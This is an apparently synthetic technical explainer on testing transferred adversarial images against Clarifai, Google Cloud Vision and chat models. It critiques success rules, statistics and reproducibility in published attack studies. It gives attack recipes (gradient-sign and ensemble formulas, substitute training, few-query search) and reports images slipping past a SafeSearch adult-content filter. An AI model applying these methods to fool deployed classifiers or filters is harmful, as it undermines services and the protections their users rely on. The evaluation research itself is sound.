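# Testing transferred adversarial images against commercial vision APIs and deployed chat models

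## What a transfer test against a deployed service measures

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. For example, a model may label an altered photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign, although a person still recognises a stop sign. The most direct way to find such an alteration is to compute it from the model's internal parameters, but companies that sell image recognition keep those private. Researchers testing a commercial product therefore often use a transfer attack, in which they make the image using their own model and then send it, unchanged, to the product. Researchers have tested image-labelling services and face recognition systems this way since 2016, and chat models that accept pictures since 2023.

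The researcher makes the image on a surrogate model and tests it on a target service, which is either a chat model or a commercial API (an interface that lets a customer's software submit an image and receive a result). Outsiders see only the target service's responses.

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and let y be the correct label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, so that f(x) = y. An untargeted attack looks for a nearby image x* with any wrong label, so that f(x*) ≠ y. A targeted attack chooses a specific wrong label y* in advance and needs f(x*) = y*. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues found that targeted images made with the methods then in use almost never kept their intended label on a second model.

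In both cases the distance between x and x* must stay under a limit called the perturbation budget, ε, which researchers usually set as the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, allowed 0.05 of the full range in their main experiments, or about 13 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root mean square of all the changes, which was about 23 steps for the images in their first comparison. A root mean square of 23 means that at least one pixel value changed by 23 or more, so a 13-step limit would have ruled those images out.

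### Why errors carry over

Two models that different teams trained separately can share an error because both learned from similar patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain "non-robust features": patterns that predict the label well, though people cannot make sense of them and small changes can reverse them. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps, so a perturbation that reverses one of these will mislead every model that relies on it. In one experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier put it in another class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new model on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new model still did well on unaltered test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the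 classes. Ilyas and colleagues grant that adversarial examples can have other causes.

If shared patterns cause transfer, attacks should transfer more often between similar models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports this in a controlled setting, where 98% of attacks transferred when dataset-wide correlations led the models to arrange their features similarly, and 5% transferred when the data had no such correlations. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) likewise concludes that transfer depends on the relation between the two models, not on the attack or the target alone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a public contest, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%. A success rate against a commercial service therefore describes the surrogate and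 the service's hidden model together. A low rate may mean that the service resists adversarial images in general or that the surrogate is too different from the service's model, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### One test from start to finish

A researcher testing an image-labelling API with 100 photographs will probably take them from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Liu and colleagues chose their 100 from the ImageNet photographs that all five of their local models classified correctly, reasoning that a transferred error means little if the model also misclassified the original.

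The service may mislabel photographs that the local models classify correctly, so the researcher first sends it the unaltered photographs to establish a clean baseline, scoring the responses by the same rule that will later decide whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the service returns no acceptable label for 20 of 100 clean photographs, then fails on 50 of the adversarial versions, including the versions of those 20. The attack's success rate is 50% over all the photographs, or 37.5% (30 of 80) over the ones the service first labeled correctly. Either figure is defensible as long as the paper states which one it gives.

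Next the researcher makes the adversarial images on the surrogate. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the surrogate's error changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

L is the surrogate's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Stronger methods take many small steps or use several surrogates at once. Using several helps because an image that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead another model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that surrogates trained to withstand adversarial images produce perturbations that transfer to a wider range of models.

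The researcher sends each adversarial image once and records the full response and the date. For a chat model, the researcher also records the exact question sent with the image.

Finally, the success rule determines which rate is reported. For an untargeted attack, this is usually the misclassification rate, the share of adversarial images for which the service returns no acceptable label of the true class. For a targeted attack, it is the matching rate, the share for which the service returns a label of the intended wrong class. Many papers report only an "attack success rate", whose meaning depends on the success rule. Liu and colleagues report "accuracy", the share of adversarial images still classified correctly, so a low number means a strong untargeted attack.

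### How much the attacker learns from the service

The test just described is query-free transfer, because no response from the service was used to make any image. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, draws the same distinction by counting the queries an attacker sends before the final image.

In a query-based attack, by contrast, the attacker submits many slightly different versions of one picture and uses the responses to adjust it until the attack succeeds or the query limit is reached. The resulting success rate measures something different from one based on a single attempt per picture. Ilyas and colleagues (2018) tested such attacks on a local ImageNet classifier with restricted output. When the attacker could see all class probabilities, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. When only the top label was visible,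 it succeeded on 90% and needed about 2.7 million. The paper quotes a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for one API from the image-recognition company Clarifai. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500 for a single picture.

Substitute training lies between these two. The attacker uses the target's answers to build the surrogate, and then makes the adversarial images on it without further help. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the procedure and used "substitute" for what is here a surrogate:

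1. Collect a small set of images of the right general kind. For handwritten digits, 100 to 150 were enough.
2. Send them to the target and keep the label that comes back for each.
3. Train a local model on these pairs.
4. For each image, compute the direction in which the local model's score for that label changes fastest, and add a copy of the image shifted a small step that way. The set doubles.
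5. Send the new images for labelling, retrain, and repeat.

The added images let the local substitute model learn where the target switches from one label to another. The substitute need not be accurate. The one built for a model hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, classified only about 81% of the test digits correctly, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images made with it. For models hosted by Amazon and Google, the misclassification rates were 96.19% and 88.94%, after 800 labelling queries each. With a neural network as the substitute, increasing the queries from 800 to 6,400 raised the Google rate from 84.50% to 97.17%. Papernot and colleagues used only the target's labels and discarded its scores, although the 2025 survey of attacks by the US standards institute NIST describes the method as relying on scores.

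The budget behind those percentages was 0.3 of the pixel range, six times the 0.05 used in the ImageNet experiments above, though people can still read simple black-and-white digits after a change that large. The Amazon model also misclassified about 8% of the clean test images, and the published rate includes such errors. More importantly, Papernot and colleagues created all three targets themselves by uploading MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, and having each company's software train a classifier on it.

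Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Google ran two separate products. Customers trained the Prediction API, which Papernot and colleagues attacked, on their own data. Google trained the Cloud Vision API on large amounts of its own data and sold it ready to use. Papernot and colleagues knew the ten possible answers and the training images, and only the training procedure and the resulting model were hidden from them. Researchers attacking a ready-made service know none of this. In 2016, Liu and colleagues ran the first query-free test of such a service, Clarifai's, and judged success by the labels it returned.

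### Query-free images from a tuned method

The service's responses can affect a transfer test's result even when every image is made without queries. Suppose a researcher tries ten combinations of surrogate and step size on a target service, then makes a fresh batch of images with the one that worked best. The responses affect the result through the choice of combination. If all ten combinations had a true success rate of 50%, and each was tried on its own 100 images, the best would still score about 58% on average in the trial by luck alone. Reporting that trial score would overstate the attack's success rate.

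*Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) openly reports choosing the parameter values that gave the highest transfer. This is the cautious choice here because the paper proposes a defence and the tuning favours the attacker. A paper that claims a query-free attack on a service would need to disclose the same tuning.

An attack can also use knowledge of the target without querying it. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks described as "black-box" use the target model's training dataset or its number of classes. Suya and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. Among attacks without queries, the most explored setting gives the attacker data from the target's training distribution, whereas in the setting closest to real APIs, the attacker's data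 has no overlap with the target's. High transfer rates between two ImageNet models are therefore weak evidence that attacks will transfer as well to a company's private model.

### A laboratory model and a live service

In a laboratory transfer test, the target model is a saved file with fixed weights. Its top answer is one of a known list of classes (1,000 for the standard ImageNet models), so a program can compare it with the correct one. Anyone who keeps the file can repeat the test years later.

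The owner of a live service can replace the model without telling users. The list of possible labels may be unpublished and very long; Suya and colleagues say Google's has tens of thousands. The service often returns only a few labels with scores. For Cloud Vision, the number of labels varies from image to image, and the scores do not add up to one. Suya and colleagues' survey found only one attack designed for such partial lists of scores, although they consider this the most likely situation for a deployed classifier.

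In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues used a query-based attack to make Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as a dog. The clean photograph had returned "skiing" and "ski". The altered one returned "dog" at 91%, then "dog like mammal", and below those "snow" at 84%, "winter" and "ice". It succeeded as a targeted attack, but whether it also counts as an untargeted success depends on whether "snow" or "winter" is an acceptable label for a picture of skiers. Testers have to settle that in advance with a label mapping, a list of the service's labels that count as correct for each class. A 2022 test of four cloud services used such a mapping together with confidence thresholds.

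The rule for what counts as a successful attack is looser still for chat models because they return free text, which may describe half the picture correctly or decline to describe it. The same request can also produce different wording on another day, so submitting each image once records only one of several possible answers.

### The success rate and its margin of error

If k of n adversarial images succeed, the success rate is k/n. The figure is an estimate, because another random draw of n photographs would have given a somewhat different count. The 95% Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. With p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

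$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 50 successes in 100 images, the centre is 0.5 and the half-width is about 0.096, so the interval runs from roughly 40% to 60%. For 500 successes in 1,000 images, it narrows to about 47% to 53%. The formula also works for success rates near 0% or 100%, where the simpler "plus or minus" calculation is unreliable. For 0 successes in 100 images, it gives an interval from 0% to about 4%, so a true rate of 3% remains possible.

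The confidence interval accounts only for the random choice of photographs. A lenient label mapping or an unannounced update to the service can shift the success rate by any amount without widening the interval. Sampling error alone is large with 100 photographs. If one attack succeeds on 50 of 100 photographs and another succeeds on 60 of a different 100, the gap could easily be chance, since two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in six.

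## Clarifai, 2016: success judged by reading the returned labels

Liu and colleagues sent Clarifai 100 unaltered ImageNet photographs and 400 adversarial versions of them, 200 targeted and 200 untargeted. In each group of 200, they made 100 images with one surrogate model and 100 with four surrogates together. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's class names, so they judged success by reading the returned labels.

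The single surrogate was VGG-16, a freely downloadable classifier from 2014. The group of four was VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all ImageNet models. For the targeted images, the researchers picked by hand a wrong class for each photograph that was far in meaning from the right one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. This makes the responses easier to judge, because if the target had been another breed of dog, a response of "dog, pet" would have fitted both the truth and the target.

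### Why one surrogate was not enough

To make a targeted image on one model, Liu and colleagues started from the photograph and took 100 steps to raise the probability of the intended class, with a penalty for moving far from the original. That model gave all the images the intended label, but the other four local models each gave it to at most 4% of them. Raising the root mean square change from about 23 to about 31 intensity levels did not help, and no model gave the intended label to more than 5% of the images made on another.

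Untargeted images made on VGG-16, by contrast, misled the other local models 78% to 95% of the time. An untargeted image only has to leave the region a model assigns to the true class, while a targeted image has to land in the region of one particular class out of 999 wrong ones. In the example Liu and colleagues plotted, the border of the true class's region lay in nearly the same place for all five models.

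Their solution was to look for an image that several models would all assign to the intended class. In slightly simplified notation, the ensemble objective is

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p_i(y^* \mid x')\Big) + \lambda \, d(x, x')$$

Here p_i(y* | x') is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the intended class y* for the candidate image x'. The weights α_i sum to one, and Liu and colleagues made them equal. The distance d(x, x') is the root mean square change, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The first term approaches zero as the average probability of the intended class approaches one.

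Because the objective averages the surrogates' probabilities, it can be nearly satisfied even when one surrogate gives the intended class a very low probability. If three surrogates give it 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is still about 0.72. The images made on the four surrogates had similarly uneven success, with VGG-16 giving the intended label to 97% of them and ResNet-50 to only 70%.

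Liu and colleagues tested the ensemble images on ResNet-152, which was not used to make them, and 38% got the intended label, compared with 2% of the images made on VGG-16 alone. The ensemble images had been changed more, by about 31 steps rather than 24, but this does not explain the gain, because only 1% of VGG-16 images remade with a change of about 31 steps got the intended label.

The 38% probably overstates the rate to expect against an unrelated model, since two of the surrogates were closely related to ResNet-152. When the researchers held out VGG-16 or GoogLeNet instead, the matching rates were 24% and 11%.

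### What Clarifai returned

Liu and colleagues judged Clarifai's labels correct for all 100 unaltered photographs. For the untargeted images, they report only that most transferred, whether they came from VGG-16 or the ensemble. "Most" could be 51 of 100 or 99 of 100, so nobody can compare this result with the untargeted rates in later papers.

For the targeted images, the paper does report how many were judged to have received labels irrelevant to the true class and how many received labels close to the intended class. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, each calculated for 100 images.

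| Surrogate | Labels irrelevant to the true class | Labels close to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% (47% to 66%) | 2% (0.6% to 7%) |
| Four models together | 76% (67% to 83%) | 18% (12% to 27%) |

The gap between 2% and 18% is too wide to be explained by the choice of photographs. The gap between 57% and 76% is less certain, even though the same photographs appear in both rows. Image-by-image results would allow a sharper comparison. At least 58 of the 100 ensemble images lost their true label but did not receive one close to the intended label.

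These intervals do not allow for differences in how people read the labels.

### Two readings of the same labels

The paper explains in one sentence how these percentages were computed: "All these numbers are computed based on a subjective measure." It does not define "irrelevant" or "close", but it prints the returned labels for seven targeted images in the main text and for more in an appendix, so readers can apply their own rules to them.

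| Photograph | Labels for the unaltered photograph | Intended class | Labels for the adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viaduct | bridge, sight, arch, river, sky | window screen | window, wall, old, decoration, design |
| Rosehip | fruit, fall, food, little, wildlife | stupa | Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic |
| Dogsled | group together, four, sledge, sled, enjoyment | rosehip | cherry, branch, fruit, food, season |
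| Pug | pug, friendship, adorable, purebred, sit | sea lion | sea seal, ocean, head, sea, cute |
| Old English sheepdog | poodle, retriever, loyalty, sit, two | abaya | veil, spirituality, religion, people, illustration |
| Swimsuit | beach, woman, adult, wear, portrait | amphibious vehicle | transportation system, vehicle, man, print, retro |
| Patas monkey | primate, monkey, safari, sit, looking | bee eater | ornithology, avian, beak, wing, feather |

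The matching rate for these seven attacks is 0% if a returned label must name the intended class, and 100% if a label from the same general subject is enough. The seven were chosen as illustrations, so the two rules may not differ this much across all 18 successes.

Two readers would probably agree that the pug image succeeded. The target was a sea lion and Clarifai returned "sea seal", and although a seal is a different animal, few people would call that a miss. The two readers would probably also agree that Clarifai labeled the patas monkey image as a bird, but they might disagree about whether any bird label counts as a success when the target was a bee eater.

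The viaduct image is harder to judge. A window screen is a mesh fitted over a window, so one reader could accept "window" as the nearest available label and another could reject it as a different object. Readers could also disagree about whether the returned labels still describe the true class, since "wall" and "old" are fair descriptions of a stone viaduct.

A stupa is a domed Buddhist shrine, so "Buddha" and "temple" are clearly related to it, though they don't mean the same thing. Neither label suggests a fruit. Most readers would accept this example if the rule allowed related subjects, but not if it required the labels to name the object itself.

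The altered dogsled was meant to be classified as rosehip, and another of the photographs shows real rosehips, so their labels can be compared. Clarifai returned "fruit" and "food" for both. It also labeled the dogsled "cherry", which is the wrong fruit, but the printed labels for the real rosehips don't include "rosehip" either. Comparing an adversarial image's labels with those for clean photographs of the target class would be fairer than looking for the ImageNet name, which the service may never use.

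Some appendix examples are more doubtful. Liu and colleagues altered an image of a French bulldog to be classified as "kite", and Clarifai returned "visuals, feather, wing, pet, print". ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, so "feather" and "wing" count as close, though a reader who pictured the toy would probably disagree. "Pet" still describes a bulldog, just as "snow" still described the skiers that Cloud Vision labelled as a dog. For a zebra image with the target "apiary", Clarifai returned "wood, people, outdoors, nature", and the last two fit a zebra on the savanna.

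A reader who accepts loosely related labels will find more matches with the intended class, but also more images whose labels still fit the true class. Applying one standard to both columns might therefore raise the 18% and lower the 76%.

For an unaltered photograph of a broom, the printed labels were "dust, brick, rustic, stone, dirty", and for one of a yurt they were "wooden, scenic, snow, rural, landscape". Neither list names the object, and the labels for a sheepdog named two other breeds. Liu and colleagues counted all of these as correct. Under a stricter rule, the clean baseline would probably have been well below 100%.

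The printed lists are incomplete. Liu and colleagues show five labels per image, ranked first by how rarely each label appeared across all their Clarifai results and then by the service's confidence. A common label such as "dog" could therefore be missing from the five even if Clarifai returned it with high confidence. In the table alone, the switch from one subject to another may look cleaner than it was in the full response.

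In the paper's local tests, the success rate depended heavily on how many labels were considered. On ResNet-152, 38% of the ensemble images had the intended class as the top label, but 87% had it in the top five. Clarifai returned several labels for each image, and the paper does not specify how many of them the person judging the results considered or whether a low-confidence label was enough to count as success.

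The paper mentions no second reader. Had two people judged the images separately, their agreement would have shown how far the result depended on the individual. Raw agreement is a poor measure when most answers are "no". If each reader accepted 18 of 100 images at random, they would still agree on about 70 of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

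Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two readers agreed on 90 of the 100 images, kappa would be about 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Hiding the intended class and asking each reader to choose it from several candidates would also help, because a reader who knows the target is "stupa" will readily connect it with "temple". Later studies replaced this kind of reading with a written label mapping or, for chat models, a model judge.

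### Random noise as a missing control

Any large enough disturbance to an image can make a classifier answer wrongly. Testers can check for this by adding random noise of the same size as the adversarial change to the same photographs. Liu and colleagues did so on their five local models but report no such test on Clarifai.

The local results suggest that the control would have mattered. Random noise with a root mean square change of about 24 steps, the same size as in the targeted VGG-16 images, made the local models misclassify between 14% and 33% of the photographs. At about 32 steps, slightly more than in the ensemble images, they misclassified between 26% and 55%. Some of the 57% and 76% on Clarifai may therefore reflect damage that any noise would cause, and some of the rise from 57% to 76% may come from the larger change to the images. Noise may well have affected Clarifai less than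 the local models, because the local figures include near misses, such as one dog breed for another, that a person reading Clarifai's labels would probably have accepted.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the 18%, because none of the five local models gave the intended label to any noisy image. The 18% is therefore better evidence that the attack itself transferred, provided that the person reading the labels applied a reasonable standard of closeness. A noise test on Clarifai would have been informative here too, because several adversarial images drew labels such as "print", "illustration", "texture" and "decoration", which may describe the visible pattern left by the perturbation. When the target is "comic book", as it was for the yurt, a label like "painting" could come from that pattern alone.

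### Repeating the test

Liu and colleagues published code and a file pairing each photograph with its intended class. The readme listed the ensemble models as still to be added. The paper gives the ensemble settings, so a researcher could rebuild both sets of targeted images. But it prints Clarifai's labels for only some of these images, so a second reader cannot rescore all 400 responses from the paper.

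Sending the images again would also require the same model. The paper does not name the Clarifai model or version it tested, although the service supplied this information around that time. Packagist's *dergus/clarifai-php* (2017), the manual for an unofficial program that connects to Clarifai, reproduces a February 2017 response containing the model name "general-v1.3", a version ID and the version's date, 13 July 2016. Liu and colleagues may well have tested this version, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

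VentureBeat's *Clarifai improves General Model 1.5 with machine-labeled datasets* (2018) reports that Clarifai released version 1.5 of its general model, the successor to 1.3, in October 2018. According to Clarifai's guide, the service uses the latest version if a request doesn't specify one. Code that omits the version could therefore reach a different model after an update without returning an error.

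It is unclear whether the 2016 version still accepts requests. According to Clarifai's *Decommissioning Legacy Models*, most of its legacy models would stop accepting public requests after 31 December 2025. The notice lists only some of them, including a later general recognition model but not the 2016 version. In May 2026 Clarifai's core engineering and research team joined the cloud company Nebius, and Nebius (2026) announced a technology licence that excludes Clarifai's legacy computer vision models. If the 2016 version still runs, a tester would need to request it by its ID.

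## Google Cloud Vision, 2019–2023: success as a changed top label

A person had to read Clarifai's labels to decide whether an attack had succeeded, but in several later tests of Google Cloud Vision, a program could decide. The researchers recorded the service's top label for the unaltered photograph and counted a success whenever the adversarial version received a different top label. This method needs no label mapping, and two teams that use it to score the same responses will get the same number. However, it also counts a success when the new label is still correct for the image.

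Most of these papers tested Cloud Vision's label detection function. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, report that it usually returns ten labels per image, covering objects, places, activities, animal species and products. According to *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022), the service omits any label with a confidence of 50% or less.

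The scores do not have to add up to one, so "dog", "beach" and "sand" can all score high for the same photograph, and all three can be right. A difference of a point or two may decide which comes first.

### How Cloud Vision became a routine test

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argued that the usual transfer tests were too easy and could mislead readers about which attack was stronger. It added three harder tests, including an attack on Cloud Vision.

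Their subject was targeted attacks, which most researchers then ran for 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted images need many more steps than untargeted ones before their transfer rate stops rising. They also changed the loss. Let z_t be the surrogate's raw score for the intended class and p_t the probability that the surrogate computes from its scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss and for their "logit" loss, which is simply −z_t, the gradients are

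$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

Once the surrogate assigns 99% probability to the intended class, the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to 0.01 and further steps achieve little. The logit gradient stays the same size, so further steps keep improving the image. Several later papers use this attack as a baseline.

Later papers also reuse the Cloud Vision test. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) follows the same protocol with 100 random images. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) takes its success rule from Zhao and colleagues, who count a targeted attack as successful if the intended class appears anywhere in the returned list. The test typically comes last, after large tables of results on local models. It is cheap, since 100 images need only a few hundred requests, and it lets researchers claim that their method works on a real product.

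*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested Cloud Vision with only the variant that had done best on the paper's local models. This avoids tuning the method on the service.

### The tests and their results

*Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to produce images that mislead several kinds of vision system at once. Most attacks raise a classifier's error on the correct label, which makes no sense for a system that reads text or draws boxes around objects. This attack instead changes the image step by step to reduce the standard deviation of a middle layer's output in the surrogate, much as lowering a photograph's contrast makes its contents harder to see. Jia and colleagues chose the layer by testing candidates on local models.

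They sent 100 images from each dataset to four Cloud Vision functions. For label detection, they compared the top label before and after the attack. They reported accuracy, so 23% means that the top label changed for 77% of the images.

Liang and Xiao (2023), in *StyLess*, used the same rule on 1,000 ImageNet photographs because Cloud Vision does not support all of ImageNet's categories. At each step, their method makes ten copies of the surrogate, altered to respond differently to colour and texture, and searches for a perturbation that misleads both the copies and the original. They tested MTDSI, a combination of existing techniques, with and without their method.

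Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, used a stricter rule. An untargeted attack succeeded only if the true class was missing from the whole returned list, and a targeted attack succeeded if the intended class was in the list. They treated labels with similar meanings as the same class. Their method retrains the surrogate so that its gradients point towards or away from what real images of a class look like. The retraining took 20 passes through the ImageNet training set, each about eight hours on one graphics processor, or nearly a week in total.

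All three teams allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 of 255 steps.

| Test | Surrogate | Images | What counts as success | Earlier methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | VGG-16 | 100 | top label changed | 59%, 61% | 77% |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 100 | top label changed | 63%, 51% | 75% |
| Zhu and colleagues, untargeted | ResNet-50 | 500 | true class missing from the list | 50.6%, 51.8% | 86.6% |
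| Zhu and colleagues, targeted | ResNet-50 | 500 | intended class in the list | 8.2%, 19.4% | 48.6% |
| Liang and Xiao | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | top label changed | 75.6% | 85.2% |

In the rows for Zhu and colleagues, the attack from Zhao and colleagues has the higher of the two earlier rates. It did no better than a standard attack in the untargeted test (a gap of six images in 500), but its targeted success rate was more than double the standard attack's.

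Jia and colleagues tested two earlier methods, MI-FGSM and DIM, and their ranking depended on the surrogate model. DIM succeeded slightly more often than MI-FGSM with VGG-16 (61% to 59%), but much less often with ResNet-152 (51% to 63%). With 100 images, either gap could be due to chance, and a reader who saw results for only one surrogate could draw the wrong conclusion about which method transfers better.

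The results on Cloud Vision's other functions are easier to interpret. SafeSearch rates how likely an image is to contain adult or violent content. Jia and colleagues gave it pornographic images and counted how many it still rated "likely" or "very likely" to be adult. With adversarial images made on VGG-16, that share fell to 35%, compared with 62% and 57% for the two earlier methods. SafeSearch has only a few fixed ratings, so a success means that a filter blocking everything rated "likely" or above would have let the picture through. In the text recognition test, the service correctly read only 4.1% of the words in the adversarial images that it had read in the clean ones.

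### When a changed label is still correct

Suppose Cloud Vision receives a photograph of a golden retriever on a beach and returns, in order, "dog", "golden retriever", "beach", "sand" and "sky". The lists below are invented examples of what it might return for altered versions of that photograph, each scored under three rules. The rule in the last column comes from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and requires that none of the original top three labels remain.

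| Labels returned, in order | Top label changed | No label for the dog | Original top three gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever, dog, beach, sand, sky | success | failure | failure |
| sheep, dog, beach, sand, sky | success | failure | failure |
| beach, sand, sky, textile | success | success | failure |
| textile, pattern, sand, art | success | success | success |
| dog, textile, pattern, art | failure | failure | failure |

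When "golden retriever" and "dog" swap places, both labels are still correct, and the new top label is more precise than the old one. When "sheep" comes first, the top label is wrong, but "dog" is still second, perhaps only one point behind, and a customer who searches a photo collection for dogs would still find the picture. The changed-top-label rule counts both cases as successes, the same as the list in which every label but "sand" has been replaced. The rule can also miss errors. In the last row, "dog" is still first, so the attack counts as a failure even though every other label is wrong.

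*Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019), which used the changed-top-label rule according to Cai and colleagues, illustrates its attack with a shark image that Cloud Vision labelled "green" after the alteration. "Green" may be a fair description of a picture taken under water. The new top label does not show whether the service still recognized the shark, since "shark" could appear lower in the list of labels.

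The choice of reference labels adds to the problem. Jia and colleagues could not match ImageNet's class names to Google's labels, so they treated the service's own answers on the clean images as correct. This sets the clean baseline at 100% by definition and hides the service's ordinary mistakes. If Cloud Vision labels a clean photograph of a wolf as "dog" and the adversarial version as "wolf", the attack counts as a success even though it corrected an error. The "baseline" row in their results table gives 82.5% for labels, but this is the best published result on the ImageNet task and was not measured on Cloud Vision.

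Zhu and colleagues avoid most of this by requiring the true class to be missing from the list and by using only photographs that the service labelled correctly before they were altered. However, the service omits labels with low confidence, so a small drop can count as a successful attack. If "dog" fell from 52% confidence on the clean photograph to 49% on the altered one, it would disappear from the list. A 2022 study of four cloud services dealt with such cut-offs by setting its own confidence thresholds.

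### Which comparisons hold

The effect of harmless label changes can be written down. Let s be the share of images on which the attack really destroys the service's recognition of the subject. Let f be the chance that the top label changes on an image whose subject the service still recognises. Leaving aside cases like the last row above, the reported rate is

$$R = s + (1 - s)\,f$$

Nobody has measured f for Cloud Vision, so we can't tell from the reported percentages how often it was really misled. If f were 40%, Liang and Xiao's 85.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 75%, and their baseline's 75.6% to about 59%. If f were 60%, the true rates would be 63% and 39%.

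The comparison between the two methods is more reliable. When f is the same for both, the reported difference is (1 − f) times the true one, so the better method still scores higher and the rule understates its lead. The ranking could be wrong only if one method produced far more harmless swaps than the other. For instance, both of Liang and Xiao's versions would have a true rate of 60% if f were 39% for the baseline and 63% for the new method. Such a gap is unlikely because the two versions share a surrogate, a budget and most of their steps, but only the full label lists could rule it out.

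Chance is not a plausible explanation for their result either. Both versions ran on the same 1,000 photographs, so the comparison depends on the photographs where only one version succeeded. The new version had 96 more successes than the baseline. Even if the two sets of successes overlapped as little as the totals allow, with 244 photographs for the new version alone and 148 for the baseline alone, the gap would be almost five standard errors.

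In a small sample, a gap between two methods may be due to chance. *Diversified Weight Pruning* tested targeted images made with four surrogates from 100 photographs, and reports success rates of 50% for its own method and 43% for the best alternative. If the new method succeeded on the same 43 photographs plus seven more, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 2% of the time. If the two methods succeeded on entirely different photographs, chance would produce one about half the time. Publishing the result for each image would show how much the successes overlap.

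Comparisons between papers are much weaker. *Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* reports 342 targeted successes on 500 images made with ResNet-50, or 68.4%, up from 232 for its baseline. Zhu and colleagues report 48.6% with the same surrogate model, the same number of images and the same stated rule for counting successes. But each team selected its own photographs and judged for itself which labels were similar enough to count, and Google may have changed the model between the two tests. The 20-point gap could come from the attacks or from any of these differences.

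Jia and colleagues' 77% success rate in 2019 and Liang and Xiao's 85.2% in 2023 don't show whether Cloud Vision became easier or harder to mislead. Both rates are based on the changed-top-label rule, but the 95% interval around the 77% runs from about 68% to 84%, and the studies used different surrogates and photographs.

### A few queries per image

Cai and colleagues report the highest untargeted rate on Cloud Vision, 91%, with a smaller budget of 12 steps. Their attack is not query-free. It uses 20 surrogates and gives each a weight that sets how much its loss counts when the perturbation is computed. The search then runs as follows:

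1. Give all 20 surrogates equal weight, make an adversarial image and send it to the service.
2. If the top label has changed, stop.
3. Otherwise pick one surrogate, make one image with its weight raised and another with its weight lowered, and send both.
4. Keep the weights whose image did more damage, and repeat with the next surrogate.

On 100 photographs that Cloud Vision had labelled correctly, this took an average of 2.9 queries per image. *Transferable Model-based Embedding* needed about eight in a similar test. FFL-PGD, which also combines a surrogate with a few queries, used two per image, and Cloud Vision was among its targets.

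With so few queries, such attacks look much like plain transfer, but only the image sent in step 1 is strictly a transfer attack. Its success rate on Cloud Vision would be directly comparable with the rates in the table of tests above, apart from the smaller budget, but the paper gives only the final rate and the average number of queries. If that average covers the 91 successful images, it would be 2.9 if 80 of them succeeded on the first query and the other 11 took 17 queries each, but also if only five succeeded on the first query and the other 86 took three each. The success rate at step 1 could thus be 80% or 5%. For a targeted test on a local model, VGG-19, Cai and colleagues do report success rates of 54% at the first query and 96% after 50.

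Retries also worsen the weaknesses of the changed-top-label rule. Every new image gives two nearly tied labels another chance to swap places, and the search stops when they do. If each attempt had a 55% chance of changing the top label, and the attempts were independent, 91% of the images would have a changed label within three tries, even if the service's answers did not guide the search. Real attempts on one photograph are not independent, so this figure only roughly indicates how much repetition alone can add.

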